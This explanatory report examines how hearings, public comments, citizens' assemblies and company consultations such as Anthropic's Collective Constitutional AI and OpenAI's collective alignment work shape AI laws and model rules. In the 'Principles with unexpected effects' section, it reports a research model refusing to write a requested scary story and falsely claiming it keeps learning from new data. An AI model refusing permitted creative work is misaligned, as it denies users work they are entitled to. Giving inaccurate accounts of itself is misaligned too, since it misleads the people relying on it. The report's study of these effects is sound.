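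The hearing could still change the details. According to Chen, Speaker Julie Menin said beforehand that the testimony would help members write legislation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made requests precise enough to check. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) went through most of the bills by number on the Chamber's behalf.

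| Bills | What they cover | What the Chamber wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Outside validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system | Risk assessments and documentation instead, for high-risk uses only |
| 2599 and 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | Definitions that leave out routine software |
| 2600 and 2605 | A right to sue, and rewards for whistleblowers | Neither |
| 2601 and 504 | Reports of AI incidents, and deepfakes | More time to verify facts, and rules aimed at actual harm |

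If bill 2602 ended up requiring only a written assessment of high-risk systems, the Chamber would have got what it asked for, and residents who wanted outside approval would have lost. A hearing can therefore have a large effect on a law even when ordinary residents have little influence over it.

In November the council passed a ban on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Menin sponsored the ban and rejected arguments against it from companies such as Uber, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026). The vote came about five weeks after the AI hearing, but the timing is weak evidence that the hearing influenced it, because Menin, the speaker and the bill's sponsor, probably supported the ban before anyone testified.

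In October 2024 the council's technology committee took testimony on four bills about AI in city government. They would have set up an office to oversee algorithms, required responsible practices, created a list of approved tools and made the city report on AI's effects on its employees, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024). Schwarz (2024), testifying for the New York Civil Liberties Union, objected that the first three lacked clear requirements and covered too little. Maestro (2024), of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, another civil rights group, welcomed the same three. Whether these bills went in the direction people had asked for therefore depends on which witness one has in mind.

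The council passed a package of these bills thirteen months later. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the technology committee, called the result "not voluntary guidelines or feel-good strategies, but enforceable standards", according to the New York City Council (2025). If she is right, the council moved towards what Schwarz wanted. But she was not a neutral judge, because she sponsored one of the bills.

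The proposed Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity became an office of algorithmic accountability. Its duties include assessing the risks of a tool before a city agency uses it and giving the public a way to comment and complain, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). Showing that the hearing changed more than the office's name would require comparing both versions of the bill with the witnesses' written recommendations.

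The fourth bill resembles a measure that did become law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may lead to protections later, but it doesn't restrict employers now.

The New York AI Act moved forward after its hearing in January 2026. Gonzalez released the hearing report on 13 May, and the bill crossed from the Senate to the Assembly three weeks later, according to BillTrack50's *NY S01169* (2025), which lists no final passage. The hearing may have helped, for example by preparing senators for the industry's objections. But the bill was already a year old when the hearing was held, and the senator who chaired it was defending the bill, so the Senate might well have passed the bill anyway.

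Wisconsin's touring committee held five hearings. The Legislature's list of them gives only dates, places and subjects, so people who spoke can't tell from it whether the committee recommended anything.

### Do agencies act on the comments they cite?

US federal agencies often cite particular comments when they explain a final rule, which makes the second step easier to observe than it is at a hearing. Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues describe, measured the third step. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change.

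The other third is not proof of influence, because an agency may cite a comment that asks for something it had already decided to do, or may change the text differently from how the commenter wanted. The two thirds may also include comments that agencies took seriously, because some commenters support a rule as written, and the right response to a bad suggestion is to explain why it is bad. The figure leaves out people whose comments the agency never cited.

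According to Tran and colleagues, other researchers have compared what large numbers of commenters requested with what the final rules contained, and found weak links at best. Evidence of companies' influence also calls for caution. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. The regulator may have reached the same view independently.

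These studies cover many subjects besides AI. On AI, the three governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied hardly reached the second step because they gave commenters so little feedback.

### Which assembly proposals do governments adopt?

Governments tend to adopt the proposals that are easiest for them. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from public participation processes in Spanish municipalities. Authorities were more likely to adopt a proposal if it cost little, did not challenge existing policy and had support inside the government. They were also more likely to adopt proposals from better-designed processes. Most of these processes were not citizens' assemblies, but ministers have much the same reasons to pick the cheap proposals from an assembly's report.

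Counting adopted proposals can therefore overstate an assembly's influence. The Swiss assembly on AI asked for lessons on scams and data protection, which schools could add at modest cost. It also asked for a new federal office and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. A government that adopted half of the proposals, but not the office or the tax, could claim a success rate of 50 per cent, while members might feel that it had ignored the most important ones. The cheap proposals are also the ones a government would most likely have adopted without an assembly, so their adoption is the weakest evidence for the fourth step.

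France's government and the members of its climate convention disagreed strongly about the government's response to the members' proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter". When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the response, they rated it 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The Swiss assembly had no such promise, because two universities had organised it and no minister had commissioned it. Its timing was fairly good, though. It met after the Swiss government decided, in February 2025, to prepare a draft law on AI for consultation by the end of 2026, and before that deadline. The draft is a natural text to compare with the assembly's 20 proposals, although a match on a popular subject such as data protection would be weak evidence of the assembly's influence.

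The Belgian panel, by contrast, had direct access to officials because a government ministry had commissioned it, but it met too late to shape the main terms of the AI Act, the European Union's central law on AI. EU negotiators had agreed on those terms in December 2023, and the panel met in 2024. Belgium's six months chairing meetings of EU ministers ended that June, and the officials who had asked for the panel's advice then lost much of their power to set the agenda. The panel could at most influence how the EU applied the Act and what it did next.

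### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland has a stronger record, partly because changing its constitution requires a referendum. The Constitutional Convention (66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair) recommended legalising same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended wider access to abortion than many politicians had expected. In 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

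The abortion assembly probably influenced the law. Campaigners had demanded a referendum for years, and one might have happened without the assembly, but the government would probably have proposed a narrower law.

The Convention also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held a referendum on it. In March 2024, after an assembly on gender equality, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support it. The care amendment's defeat is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's own proposal.

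Referendums made earlier Irish assemblies hard to ignore, but most proposals on AI would not need one. The Irish parliament could create a regulator by ordinary law, or do nothing, without asking voters. An Irish assembly on AI would therefore be easier to ignore, unless the government promised a substitute, such as a vote in parliament on each recommendation.

Ireland had still not set up a citizens' assembly on AI when a parliamentary committee repeated its call for one in June 2026. The committee had first recommended it in an interim report with 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to act after the second report. Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, one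 of the governing parties, so even support from inside the coalition had not been enough to get the assembly set up.

The same first report asked for a National AI Office by August 2026. The government had already announced the office and that deadline in September 2025, so its opening would not show that the committee had any influence. The assembly is a better test of the committee's influence because the government had not already promised it.

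### What California did with its online input

Engaged California produced its first plan after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. More than 900 people took part and weighed 19 policy options, according to *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, a May 2026 commentary in the Miami Herald by Jeffery Marino and Micah Weinberg. They describe the plan as "visibly shaping decisions" on burying power lines, fire-resistant rebuilding and faster permits. Neither is an independent source, since Marino runs the state office behind the programme and Weinberg helped to design it.

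Faster permits are a doubtful example of residents changing policy. Governor Gavin Newsom suspended several permit rules for rebuilding on 12 January 2025, while the fires were still burning and weeks before the state launched the programme. Residents may have encouraged officials to go further, but the idea did not start with them. A fairer test would be to find something in the plan that officials had not already proposed and check whether it happened.

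It is even harder to show that the AI consultation led to a law. The state published its findings in October 2026. By then, Newsom had signed laws that limit the use of AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Unions had campaigned for such laws. Even the third step is debatable here, because another version of the article's headline has "only some" instead of "most".

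Staff could see themes emerging while people were still answering the questionnaire, so the public's views may have reached Governor Newsom before the report did. But the questionnaire opened in May, and California lawmakers normally have to introduce their bills by February. The answers probably did not prompt the bills, though they could have led to an amendment or made Newsom more willing to sign. They probably did not prompt the data-centre laws he signed in September either, even though those laws match one of the consultation's three leading themes. Bills introduced in 2027 will be a better test, especially if they contain details that participants suggested and unions did not.

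### AB 2103: a duty to report, but not to reply

Newsom signed a law on the consultation programme itself, AB 2103, on 19 September 2026, after the Assembly approved the final version by 79 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026). The law formally establishes Engaged California within the state's Office of Data and Innovation from 1 January 2027. The speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the Senate or the governor's secretary of government operations can choose a topic, which must be one the state could reasonably act on. Outside groups that help pay for the programme may not choose topics or take part in the deliberations.

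The law mainly makes results easier to follow. Each February the office must report to the chair of the legislature's joint budget committee on what participants recommended and whether carrying out the recommendations would take a new law or more money. For earlier deliberations, the report must also cover whether anyone implemented the recommendations and whether they helped with the original problem. If the office does this properly, Californians will be able to check the third step without searching through bills.

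But the office that runs the programme writes the report, and the law doesn't require officials who reject a recommendation to explain why. The legislature doesn't have to vote on anything. The report also doesn't have to address whether the state would have acted anyway.

One clause also appears to cite the wrong part of the bill. It requires the office to report whether participants met certain "criteria", but the clause it cites is about keeping the platform up to date. The duty to seek a diverse group of participants is in a different paragraph. Unless lawmakers correct the reference, the office could leave out much of the demographic information promised in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an official analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

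The law doesn't guarantee that there will be more deliberations, either. The office has to run one only if someone selects a topic and the money is available, which can come from the legislature or another state body. A declared state of emergency also qualifies. The analysis found that the office could absorb its own costs, though the work for other agencies might cost more than $150,000 a year in total. It listed no opponents. A programme is easy to support when it costs little and nobody has to follow its results. Font and colleagues found that governments adopted similar proposals.

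### Who can act on the result?

A person's input must go through more steps in some processes than in others before it can become binding. The table shows who receives it first and who else has to agree.

| Process | Who receives the input | What they can do themselves | Who else usually has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Council hearing | Council members | Pass a city bill | The mayor, unless the council overrides a veto |
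| New York State Senate hearing | State senators | Pass a bill in one chamber | The Assembly and the governor |
| Federal call for comment on a rule | The agency writing the rule | Issue a binding rule | The White House, for major rules |
| Irish assembly on the constitution | The parliament | Propose an amendment | Voters |
| Swiss assembly on AI | Anyone who takes up the report | Depends on the reader | The government and parliament, for most proposals |
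| Engaged California | State agencies and the governor | Change how agencies work | The legislature, for a new law or more money |

Having fewer steps between public input and a decision helps, but it doesn't guarantee influence. A federal agency can change its own rule, yet most of the citations in Love's study came with no change. The Irish assemblies needed both parliament and the voters to agree, yet they have the best record in the table. An AI company perhaps has the fewest steps, since it can rewrite the rules for its own model.

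One advantage of hearings over the other methods is that council members vote publicly after hearing testimony, so a witness can find out how a particular member voted. By contrast, a Californian whose comment is grouped under a theme called "accountability" has no one person to hold responsible.

Even when lawmakers want to follow the public, a higher level of government may override them. In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state and city law, and a state can often override its cities. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities working out their own approaches because no broad national law on AI exists. It also notes that few of the many AI bills across the country have become law.

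Congress could replace these local rules with national ones, and some politicians have tried to stop states from making their own. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may make legislators more cautious about what they promise the public.

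Businesses also have reasons to want state or federal lawmakers to decide instead of the city. Tomkowitz asked the city council to consider whether its bills were still necessary now that New York State had the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and urged it to coordinate with state and federal efforts. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies to follow. But if the council left the decision to the state or federal government, a resident who waited nine hours to speak at City Hall would have to make their case again in Albany or Washington.

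## How has public input been turned into rules for an AI model?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how a model should behave and used some of the answers. Little of this input is known to have reached models in public use. The clearest cases are a principle about disability rights in Claude and a clarified rule on political content in OpenAI's Model Spec. No developer appears to have trained a model on a citizens' assembly's proposals or on testimony from a hearing.

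### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The first full attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes every stage, from recruiting participants to testing the finished model. Huang and colleagues are open about how often the staff had to use their own judgement.

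| Stage | What the public did | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 1,002 American adults took part | To leave out people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Starting the discussion | Saw some of 21 example statements | Which examples to write, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles |
| Adding and voting | Added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | Which statements to remove or reword, leaving 275 |
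| Selecting | – | To rank statements by Polis's consensus score and stop at 95 ideas |
| Merging | – | Which statements meant the same thing |
| Rewriting | – | How to phrase each one as an instruction, giving 75 principles |
| Training | – | To weight the principles equally and use the same prompts as for Anthropic's text |

The participants matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the team could not balance them by race using the survey company's records. The team screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority of the public.

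Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which cut down on repetition and nonsense. They cast about 38 votes each. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, but that figure is the number of votes divided by the number of statements.

Moderators removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a chatbot's principles would not give it a way to report a crime. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails and fill in forms, so a model's principles could affect whether it reports a crime.

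Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so a statement needed the support of roughly 85 per cent of each group or, for example, 95 per cent of one and 76 per cent of the other.

The team set the 0.72 cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not to mark a meaningful level of agreement. They counted 95 separate ideas in that constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two texts were similar in length and density.

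The cut-off removed some proposals that hardly anyone liked, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". It also removed two statements about a serious political disagreement, because neither won enough support from both groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Staff had written both as examples, so they had at least tried to raise the question.

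Choosing rules by consensus score tends to exclude rules on questions where reasonable people disagree, which is where a model most needs a written rule. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two of the chosen principles conflict.

### How the public's text differed from Anthropic's

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles and the company's own 58. About half the concepts overlap. For example, both sets include principles against cruelty, discrimination and threats to humanity.

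The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, with principles on giving balanced information and favouring facts over opinion. It also covers accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's version does not specifically mention. It tends to describe good behaviour, such as being friendly or creative, while Anthropic's more often lists things to avoid.

Anthropic's text has principles that the public's lacks, such as avoiding the impression of medical authority and preferring answers suitable for children. Four other principles concern offence to people from non-Western, poorer or less industrialised cultures. The public's text has no close equivalent of those four, perhaps because all the participants were American.

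Some of the public's principles are too vague to be very useful. "Choose the response that is more convenient" does not specify convenient for whom, and "Choose the response that is most acceptable" does not define what people find acceptable. Both must have scored well in the vote, since principles this vague are hard to object to.

### Training on the two texts

The researchers trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI, a two-stage method that Anthropic published in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, then learns from the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Those choices train a scoring system, which rewards the model for answers like those the judge picked.

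Staff turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful" because the judge in the second stage needs an instruction for comparing two answers. They also merged similar statements, because if the judge draws principles at random and ten of them are about objectivity, objectivity gets ten times the weight of an idea that appears once. Merging keeps an idea from getting extra weight just because many people typed it, but it also discards a possible sign that they cared about it.

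Everything except the constitution was the same for both models, including the original training data and the random settings. The main results were:

| Test | Model trained on the public's text | Model trained on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |
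| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 22 means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 per cent of the time. This gap was barely statistically significant, so the two models were close, with a slight advantage for Anthropic's text on harmlessness.

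The bias test uses questions that don't include enough information to answer them, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public's text reduced bias by a comparatively large amount on disability, which fits its principle on that subject. But the experiment compared only two documents, with one model trained on each, so it cannot show that members of the public generally write less biased constitutions than company staff do. If an Anthropic employee had added the same principles about fairness and disability, the result would presumably have been much the same.

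A separate test compared the models' answers with American political opinion. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The model trained on the public's constitution, which a balanced sample of Americans had voted for, matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the other model did, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are.

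### Principles with unexpected effects

Huang and colleagues also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. The model trained on the public's text clearly did better when asked whether the moon landing was faked. It explained why the landing was real, while the other model responded that it had no view on controversial claims.

It did worse on two other prompts. One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's text started the story. The people who voted for that principle may have had threatening chatbots in mind, but they probably did not mean to ban scary stories.

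Another principle favoured answers that showed learning and improvement. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public's text answered that its creators were constantly training it on new data and that it got smarter the more it saw. The other model gave the more accurate answer that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experience. The public had also asked for answers to be as truthful as possible, so the first model seems to have broken one of the public's principles by following another.

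These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often such problems occur. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour next time, so they can see what an abstract rule would do before voting on it.

### What reached Claude

The model trained on the public's text was for research. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said that it had added one principle from this work to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. The public's text had 75 principles, but about half of its ideas already had a counterpart in Anthropic's text. It is fairer to compare the one addition with the other half, though it is still a small share of those.

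In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different kind of constitution, a long document in ordinary prose that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They list five named authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

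Anthropic also asked outsiders to review the constitution. Willison (2026) counted fifteen, including two Catholic clergymen, one of them a bishop with a background in moral theology. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company also drew on experts in law, psychology and philosophy. A bishop may raise objections that a software engineer would miss. This is still expert review, because Anthropic picked the reviewers for what they know, whereas the 2023 participants needed no credentials and had an equal vote.

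The new format also makes the public's influence harder to trace. Anyone can check whether a list of 58 short principles includes one about disability. But in a document of more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a public suggestion could appear as half a sentence or a change of emphasis, and the person who made it might never recognise it.

The document also covers new subjects. Fortune (2026) reports that it considers whether Claude might be conscious and have moral rights. The 2023 vote offers little guidance on this question. Of the rejected statements that Huang and colleagues quote, the closest is "AI should have emotion", which few participants supported. That statement is about how AI should be designed, not how to treat a system that might already have feelings.

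Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that it should, calling the document "at best a second draft" and arguing that it is too early to make amendments difficult. A revision could draw on another public exercise, but if the document is easy to amend, the company can also remove whatever the public adds.

### OpenAI asked people to judge answers

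In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to its *Collective Alignment*. It then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions in connection with the February 2025 version of the Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a fuller study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. It did not ask them to read the Model Spec or propose rules.

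This method avoids the trouble with the scary story, because people can see what they are approving. But someone else has to work out the rule behind their choices. A participant who ranks a refusal last may think the model should have helped, or may just have found the refusal preachy.

To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec and rank the same four answers. Participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work does, random guessing would have agreed 50 per cent of the time.

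The result is encouraging for OpenAI, but it depends on the model that did the ranking. Much of the Spec is open to interpretation, and that model had already been trained on data about what people prefer. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced the rankings.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to make to the Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the public's views. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The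 researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how people would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal thoughts, though no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

### Which changes OpenAI accepted

Staff then weighed the proposals internally against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. The table shows the decisions described in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two commercial summaries of OpenAI's announcement.

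| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | The risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

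The old rule already allowed general political persuasion as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording kept that condition and clarified the rule's scope. The other two proposals had considerable support from participants and would have made bigger changes, but OpenAI did not adopt them. Spanish municipalities similarly adopted the public proposals that did not challenge existing policy.

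OpenAI had a good argument about tailored political messages, though. A letter written to persuade one nurse may look harmless, but a million such letters, each adjusted to its reader, could distort an election. The ranking exercise had participants judge one conversation at a time, so it did not present them with the larger case. A group with several days and some experts might have considered that case, and might have reached the same conclusion as the company.

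OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its final wording captured what they meant. Asking them would be an easy improvement for the next round, since many were later willing to return.

### A second use of the same answers

In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what participants had written. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these into a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

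The full version keeps the disagreements. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another is to include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt and is meant to remove conflicts, but it does not always do so. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", its criteria require the model both to avoid personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with conservative religious beliefs would surely see that affirmation as an opinion.

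The full version also scores a model's answers with a formula that contains its own value judgement. Each criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average is worth 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10. Hitzig and colleagues wanted criteria with more raters to count for more, with diminishing returns, but the formula gives a lot of weight to one person with a strong view.

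The scores were tested on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study. They predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time. Individuals disagree, so no single score could match them all. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order.

Hitzig and colleagues then scored five models from the GPT-5 family. All got more than half the available marks, and an internal version that more readily complies with harmful requests scored lowest. So far, they have used public preferences to measure models and have not reported training one on them. A developer could use the same scores as a reward in training, but that would train the participants' prejudices into the model along with their good sense. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always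 better.

### From the written rule to the model's behaviour

Changing the Model Spec does not immediately change ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the text usually describes behaviour the company is aiming for up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it or fail to cover an unusual situation. OpenAI has published test scenarios for checking how closely its models follow it.

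Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the rules, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The company also uses public feedback from forms, published criticism and studies like the one above, and says this feedback has led to many changes since 2024.

OpenAI's Model Spec places hard rules, which no user or developer can override, above defaults, which apply only until someone asks for something different. OpenAI said in its 2025 study that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in this hierarchy. The public may therefore have much more influence over how a model handles a political question by default than over what it must always refuse.

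### Company forums on chatbots and agents

Meta and other companies have consulted groups of about 500 to 1,600 people through Stanford's deliberative polls. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI brought together people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and its 2024 forum on AI agents included people from India and Nigeria. Another forum on agents, in November 2025, was for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

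Participants' support was often conditional. In Meta's forums, for example, they were willing to let a chatbot remember earlier conversations if users were told about it. In the multi-company forum, people were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than with agents acting on medical or financial matters.

Answers from these forums are more considered than a quick vote, but many concern the product rather than the model. A company can add a notice or a setting to turn memory on or off without retraining the model. To turn "be careful with money" into a trained rule, staff would have to decide which actions need approval, above what sum, and what the agent should do if the user doesn't reply. Meta treated the forums as guidance and did not commit to following the results. To show that a forum had changed a model's behaviour, a company would need to publish the relevant rule before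 and after the change, as OpenAI did with its rule on political content.

### Why testimony is harder to use

A Polis statement needs little further work before it can be used to train a model, because it contains one idea in one sentence and many people have voted on it. Testimony at a hearing needs more work, because it may combine several ideas with a personal story, and the people attending don't vote on any of them.

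Most of the testimony is also addressed to lawmakers. The New York woman who lost her prescription because of her dog's record needed someone to correct a database, and no rule for a chatbot would have helped her. When Jumaane Williams said that chatbots had helped people plan mass shootings, he was describing a model's behaviour, but developers already tell their models not to help with this. They need to know how the instruction failed, and they would learn more about that from a log of the conversation than from a speech.

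An organiser could combine the two methods by taking each remark about how a model should behave from the New York transcript, rewriting it as a short statement and asking a random sample of people to vote on the statements in Polis. The witnesses would supply ideas that a survey company's panel might never think of, and the vote would show how widely other people shared them. Staff would still have to make the same judgements about wording and duplicates.

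Stories might be more useful as test cases than as rules. A parent's account of what a chatbot told a child in distress gives developers a realistic situation, and participants could write criteria for a better answer, as they did for OpenAI. *A million authors of alignment* suggests that, before developers start rewarding preferred answers, they train models directly on stories that communities write for that purpose. By contrast, witnesses at a hearing agreed to have their words on the public record but may not have expected a company to train a product on them.

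### The indirect route through the law

A hearing can still affect a model indirectly. A witness persuades a lawmaker, the legislature passes a bill, the company's lawyers work out what it requires, and staff change the model or the systems around it. California's law on companion chatbots, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is the kind of rule that can result. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human.

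Unlike a constitution, a law like this can bind every company, but it often doesn't specify how to comply. A developer might retrain its model to respond differently, or leave the model unchanged and add a separate filter that detects certain phrases and displays a helpline number.

It is also hard to tell from a company's rules which ones came from lawmakers. OpenAI's Model Spec now has principles for users under 18. In its account of how it updates the Spec, OpenAI gives these principles as an example of rules that follow from new products and capabilities, but legislators and parents had also been pressing for such protection.

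Unlike hearings, citizens' assemblies produce an agreed text, but they usually address it to a government. The Swiss assembly came close to influencing a model more directly, because its organiser, EPFL, also helped to build the language model Apertus. Its members asked for a federal office, job retraining and a tax, none of which can go into a model's training. Their preamble also called for limits on AI's autonomous decisions, which could go into training if someone specified which decisions to limit. EPFL could reconvene the 40 members, show them several answers from Apertus to the same difficult question and ask them to agree on a rule for choosing among the answers.

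## What would make values chosen this way legitimate?

None of the methods described so far meets every requirement political theorists commonly set for a legitimate decision. Hearings are best at holding somebody accountable for the result, and citizens' assemblies at bringing together a cross-section of people who have to give each other reasons. No developer has yet let members of the public decide how a widely used AI model should behave.

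A legitimate decision is not necessarily a correct one. Suppose EPFL did reconvene the Swiss assembly's 40 members, and they agreed that Apertus should answer adults' questions about illegal drugs frankly. A mother in Geneva may think that this rule will get someone killed. Learning that 40 strangers disagree will not change her mind, so she needs some other reason to accept the rule as properly made. Theorists disagree about what that reason could be, but five requirements come up often:

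1. The decision includes the people it affects. Otherwise those who decide can push the costs onto people who are absent.
2. The participants have the authority to decide. Knowing a lot about a subject does not entitle anyone to rule other people.
3. The decision rests on reasons that others can weigh. The losing side can then check whether anyone took its objections seriously.
4. Somebody answers for the result. People who face no consequences for a careless decision have less reason to avoid one.
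5. The public can get the decision revised. Any group can be wrong, and people accept defeat more easily if they can try again.

Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to accept results they dislike if they think the process was fair and inclusive. This finding is useful to an organiser, but people can be wrong about whether a process was fair.

### How the methods compare

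| Method | Who is included | Who has authority | Reasons | Who answers for it | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | Anyone who can attend or call in, but few do | Lawmakers, from voters | Public testimony, though lawmakers need not explain their votes | Lawmakers, at elections | A later vote |
| Written comment | Anyone who writes in, but few do | The agency, from the law | Agencies often reply to some comments | Officials, through elected leaders | A new rule |
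| Citizens' assembly | A rough cross-section of the population | Members can usually only advise | Members discuss, and often publish their reasons | Nobody, once members go home | Only if someone calls another |
| Online deliberation platform | Depends on how people join | Participants can usually only advise | From bare votes to live discussion | The organiser | Easy to repeat, if the organiser wants to |

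Hearings do well on authority, accountability and revision because an elected body holds them. New Yorkers chose their council members and can remove them. Their weak point is unequal access, and elections only partly correct it because each voter has one vote to cover rent, policing, schools and AI.

Unlike elected politicians, members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery and have no donors to please or seat to defend, so they can decide based on the arguments. But voters can't punish them for a bad decision.

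Online platforms vary more in how much they show of people's reasons. Polis shows someone on the losing side how many people in each group agreed with a statement, but not why. Participants in a deliberative poll hear reasons, though the published results are mostly percentages.

A company that consults the public about its model can easily revise the resulting rules. But that doesn't make the rules legitimate if only the company can reopen the question. A user who objects to a rule can complain or switch to another product, but can't force a new vote.

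### Can a small random group decide for everyone?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such a group the power to decide would be undemocratic because everyone else would have to defer to it blindly. In her sense, people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the group to decide as they would have if they had thought about the question with the relevant information.

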